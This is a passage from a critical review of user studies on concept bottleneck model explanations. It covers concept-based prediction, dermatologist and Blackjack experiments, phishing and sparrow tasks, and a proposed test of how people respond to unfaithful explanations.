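Concept explanations seem likely to produce this illusion, because people can easily mistake understanding the words "striped chest" for understanding the model. Like Xuan and colleagues' results on other formats, this is a reason to expect that concept explanations give people a false sense of understanding, but it doesn't show that they do.

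Asking people whether they understand a model is a weak test if they overestimate their understanding. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) consider it promising to have people predict what a system will do and then interview them.

### Predicting a model's output from concepts

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* reports a test of how well 125 people recruited online could predict a model's output. Each participant saw ten photographs of scenes and guessed which of four classes the model had chosen for each. Three groups first ticked which concepts were present in the photograph, from a list of 8, 16 or 32 depending on the group, and were shown a score for each class calculated from their ticks. A fourth group saw ten example pictures of each class instead of concepts.

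| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognised" is the share of a photograph's concepts that participants ticked. For the concept groups, the last column treats the class that scored highest based on their ticks as their answer, rather than their own final guess. All the groups did much better than the 25% expected from guessing, but concepts gave almost no advantage over examples. Results within each group varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points.

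The researchers used only photographs for which the correct concepts led to the model's actual output. Someone who ticked every concept correctly would have scored 100%, so people in the concept groups fell short only because they misjudged what was in the picture. Even when the explanation is right, people can't reliably work out a model's answer from its concepts if they don't see the same concepts in the image.

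When asked to weigh simplicity against accuracy, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend at most 32, far fewer than the 112 in the usual bird models. But their experiment can't show over-trust, because participants never saw a photograph for which the explanation led to the wrong output.

### Skin specialists and Blackjack players

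Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let people work with CBMs and correct the models' concepts. In the first of two experiments, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each examined ten photographs of either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. For each photograph, a model gave a diagnosis and scores for concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". Seven of its ten diagnoses were right. The doctors could change any score with a slider and see whether the diagnosis changed.

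Doctors' diagnoses matched the model's in 72 of 88 readings (82%) when they left the concepts alone, and matched its original diagnosis in 21 of 32 readings (66%) when they changed at least one concept. Furby and colleagues conclude that doctors who changed no concepts trusted the model too much, since it was right only 70% of the time, and that changing concepts brought trust closer to the model's accuracy.

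The figures don't establish this, because doctors may have used the sliders when they already disagreed with the model. The model's 70% accuracy is also for all 120 readings, not the 88 without corrections. The model was wrong in 36 readings. If doctors made corrections in 20 of those, the model was right in 72 of the 88 readings without corrections, which is as often as the doctors agreed with it. That split is hypothetical, but it shows that the same agreement rates could arise without over-trust. The reported p-value of 0.03 is also doubtful, because the margins of error were calculated as if readings by the same doctor were independent.

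The doctors were right in 78% of readings, compared with the model's 70%. If they chose only between the two conditions, the totals imply that they agreed with the model in about half of the 36 readings where it was wrong. They may have followed the model, or the photographs may have been difficult for everyone. No doctor diagnosed those photographs without the model, so we can't tell which.

The second experiment had 104 players of Blackjack, most of them university staff or students. Each played one game alone and 14 with a model that suggested moves, using concepts such as the total value of the player's cards. Half the players had an accurate model, which chose the best move 98.9% of the time on test data, and half had one that did so 81.3% of the time. The table compares players who saw only the suggested move with players who also saw the concepts but couldn't change them:

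| Model | What players saw | Agreed with the model | Chose the best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Move only | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| Accurate | Move and concepts | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate | Move only | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Less accurate | Move and concepts | 73.9% | 81.4% |

Showing players the concepts increased both how often they agreed with the model and how often they chose the best move. These differences were statistically significant when the researchers combined the results for the two models. If anything, players relied on the accurate model too little. If that model did as well in the games as on test data, players who saw its concepts must have rejected a correct suggestion in at least 14% of their moves. Furby and colleagues suggest that some players had their own strategies.

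Other groups could also correct the concepts. When players did so, their move matched the model's suggestion in 86.7% of cases, compared with 77.1% when nobody changed a concept. The researchers see a risk of over-trust, because the extra agreement raised accuracy only for players with the less accurate model. But they counted a move as a match if it agreed with any suggestion the model had shown before, during or after the changes. A player who moved the sliders until the model suggested the move she already had in mind would count as agreeing with it. Counted this way, corrections can only raise agreement, so the increase is poor evidence of trust.

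At the end, players rated how well the model's explanations helped them understand it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who saw the accurate model's moves without any explanation gave an average rating of 0.74, the same as some groups that saw concepts, and the highest average for any group was 0.78. Such ratings evidently don't measure what people learned from an explanation.

### Phishing emails and sparrows

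Bogani, Debole and colleagues report the two largest experiments in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026). In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, a familiar task with vague concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people classified sparrows as Le Conte's or Savannah, an unfamiliar task with visible concepts such as "striped chest".

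Each participant judged ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong. One group worked alone, a second saw the model's label, a third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could switch those concepts on or off and watch the label respond. The table shows how often participants gave the right answer:

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows the model got right |
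|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

All three kinds of help improved accuracy on emails. On sparrows, both kinds of concept explanation improved overall accuracy significantly, while the label alone did not. But the groups with concepts did not do significantly better than the label-only group in either experiment.

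On the emails that the model got wrong, where over-reliance would show, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. This counts against the simple worry that concepts make people accept whatever a model tells them. The result is fragile, though, because people who could also change the concepts did not do significantly better than the label-only group.

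In the sparrow task, by contrast, concepts did not help people resist the model's mistakes any better than the label did. The overall accuracy figures imply that people with fixed concepts got only about half of these birds right, compared with roughly 70% for people working alone. Bogani and colleagues don't count this difference as significant because its p-value is 0.058 after adjusting for 12 comparisons, while the adjusted p-value for the encouraging email result is 0.047. Without the adjustment, both p-values are between 0.004 and 0.005, so the evidence that concepts were associated with over-reliance in the sparrow task is almost as strong as the evidence that they reduced it in the email task.

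The comparison with people working alone also has a weakness. The sparrow experiment excluded 196 people who failed attention checks, and 130 of them were in the group without help. Those who remained in that group may have been unusually careful, which would make the other groups look worse than they were.

People can over-rely on a model and still benefit from it. On sparrows, people with fixed concepts did 16 points better than alone when the model was right and roughly 19 points worse when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for models of any accuracy, the concepts would help on average as long as the model was right a little more than half the time. That average benefit may not justify using them if the model's rare mistakes are serious, such as calling a melanoma harmless.

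The difference between the tasks may come from what people already knew. Most adults have an idea of what a fraudulent email looks like, and a list of concepts may prompt them to compare that idea with the model's output. The sparrow participants had seen three example photographs of each species and a short description of each concept, so they had less reason to reject the model's answers. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

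### How people use the chance to intervene

Unlike simulated users, real people often don't use the controls for changing concepts. In Bogani and colleagues' study, about 35% of the participants who could change concepts never did. In Furby and colleagues' experiments, 5 of the 12 doctors didn't use the sliders, and neither did 29 of the 52 Blackjack players who had them.

Those who intervened were more likely to change concepts the model had got wrong than ones it had got right. On sparrows, participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. On emails, where it was harder to say whether a concept was present, the figures were 22% and 9%. Even on sparrows, participants left about two thirds of the model's concept errors uncorrected, although the researchers had chosen photographs that showed all the relevant body parts.

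Many changes were not meant as corrections. Furby and colleagues counted a change as a correction if someone moved a concept only once and set it close to 0 or 1, and they counted all other changes as attempts to explore how the model worked. By this rule, the doctors made 48 corrections and 45 exploratory changes, and the players made 83 corrections and 160 exploratory changes. The rule is only a guess at people's intentions, but the pattern over time fits it. People made fewer changes as they got used to the model, except that Blackjack players kept changing concepts the model had misread at about the same rate.

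Letting users change concepts might help protect them from a false sense of understanding, because a user who sees that a change has no effect learns that the concept matters less than she thought. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 changes altered the diagnosis, and only 29 of the players' 243 altered the suggested move. Corrections by real people usually made the concept scores more accurate, but they clearly improved the model's own labels only for the less accurate Blackjack model. Furby and colleagues think the models relied on different concepts from the ones people considered important.

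It is less clear whether intervening helps people make better decisions. On sparrows, participants were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. When Bogani and colleagues left out people who never touched the concepts, accuracy in the interactive sparrow group rose to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79%.

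People who use the controls may be more careful, and leaving out the others undoes the random assignment that made the groups comparable. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement on emails. Their own estimates weaken that argument. After the exclusion, the interactive group's odds of a right answer rose from 1.15 to 1.41 times those of the label-only group on emails, and from 1.39 to 1.89 times on sparrows. One would expect a rise on both tasks if the exclusion removed less careful people.

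Intervening could also help just by making people think. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which makes people engage with a decision before they accept advice, among the methods that improved appropriate reliance in the experiments they reviewed. They report that explanations based on examples or feature importance had no effect. How people use a concept explanation may therefore affect their reliance more than whether they see one.

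### Trust ratings and visible mistakes

Bogani and colleagues also asked the participants who had help from the model to rate statements such as "I am wary of the system". Seeing concepts did not raise overall trust in either experiment, compared with seeing only the label. People who had changed at least one concept agreed slightly less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice. Participants' confidence in their own answers did rise in one case. People who could change the sparrow concepts had a median confidence of 4 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3 for people working alone. They were also more accurate, so the extra confidence was at least partly justified.

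A further analysis of the sparrow data, which Bogani and colleagues describe as exploratory, suggests that people lose trust when they see a model get its concepts wrong. People shown a fixed list of concepts seemed less likely to follow a correct label when the list had more errors. This didn't happen when people could change the concepts. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but the trend within each group was not, and no photograph had more than two concept errors.

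If the finding holds, it is reassuring only about mistakes users can see, such as a striped chest reported on a plain bird. Users wouldn't notice the problem with a leaky or badly grounded score that happens to be correct, and such a score may even increase their trust in a model that doesn't deserve it.

### Testing people with unfaithful explanations

The models in the sparrow and email experiments were unlikely to reveal that danger. Bogani and colleagues trained the concept encoder and the label predictor independently, which limits leakage. They also kept both sparrow species out of the encoder's training data, so it couldn't have learned to recognise either species and fill in its usual attributes. When given the true concepts, the label predictor identified every test sparrow correctly, so no important concept was missing.

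The screen showed each concept only as detected or not, while the label predictor used the strength of each score. The instructions warned participants that the same set of detected concepts could therefore lead to different labels, and that blindly trusting the system could lead to errors. The most accurate participants in each group also earned a bonus. Users of a real product may get no such warning and have less reason to be careful. They may also face many more than the study's two classes and six concepts.

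None of these experiments compared how people respond to faithful concept explanations with how they respond to ones known to be leaky or unfaithful, which would test the worry directly. Researchers could do this with two models that give the same labels and display the same concepts for a chosen set of photographs. One model would predict labels from the displayed values alone, and the other would also use small differences in the concept scores that the screen doesn't show. Each participant would see several explanations from one of the models, then predict what that model would do if a particular concept changed and rate how sure they were. If both groups were equally confident but the group with the leaky model made worse predictions, the leaky explanations would have given people a false sense of understanding.

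A test of over-reliance would also need photographs that both models get wrong, and a group that works without help. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues that extends measures of reliance to cases where a system's answer is right but its explanation is wrong, or the reverse.
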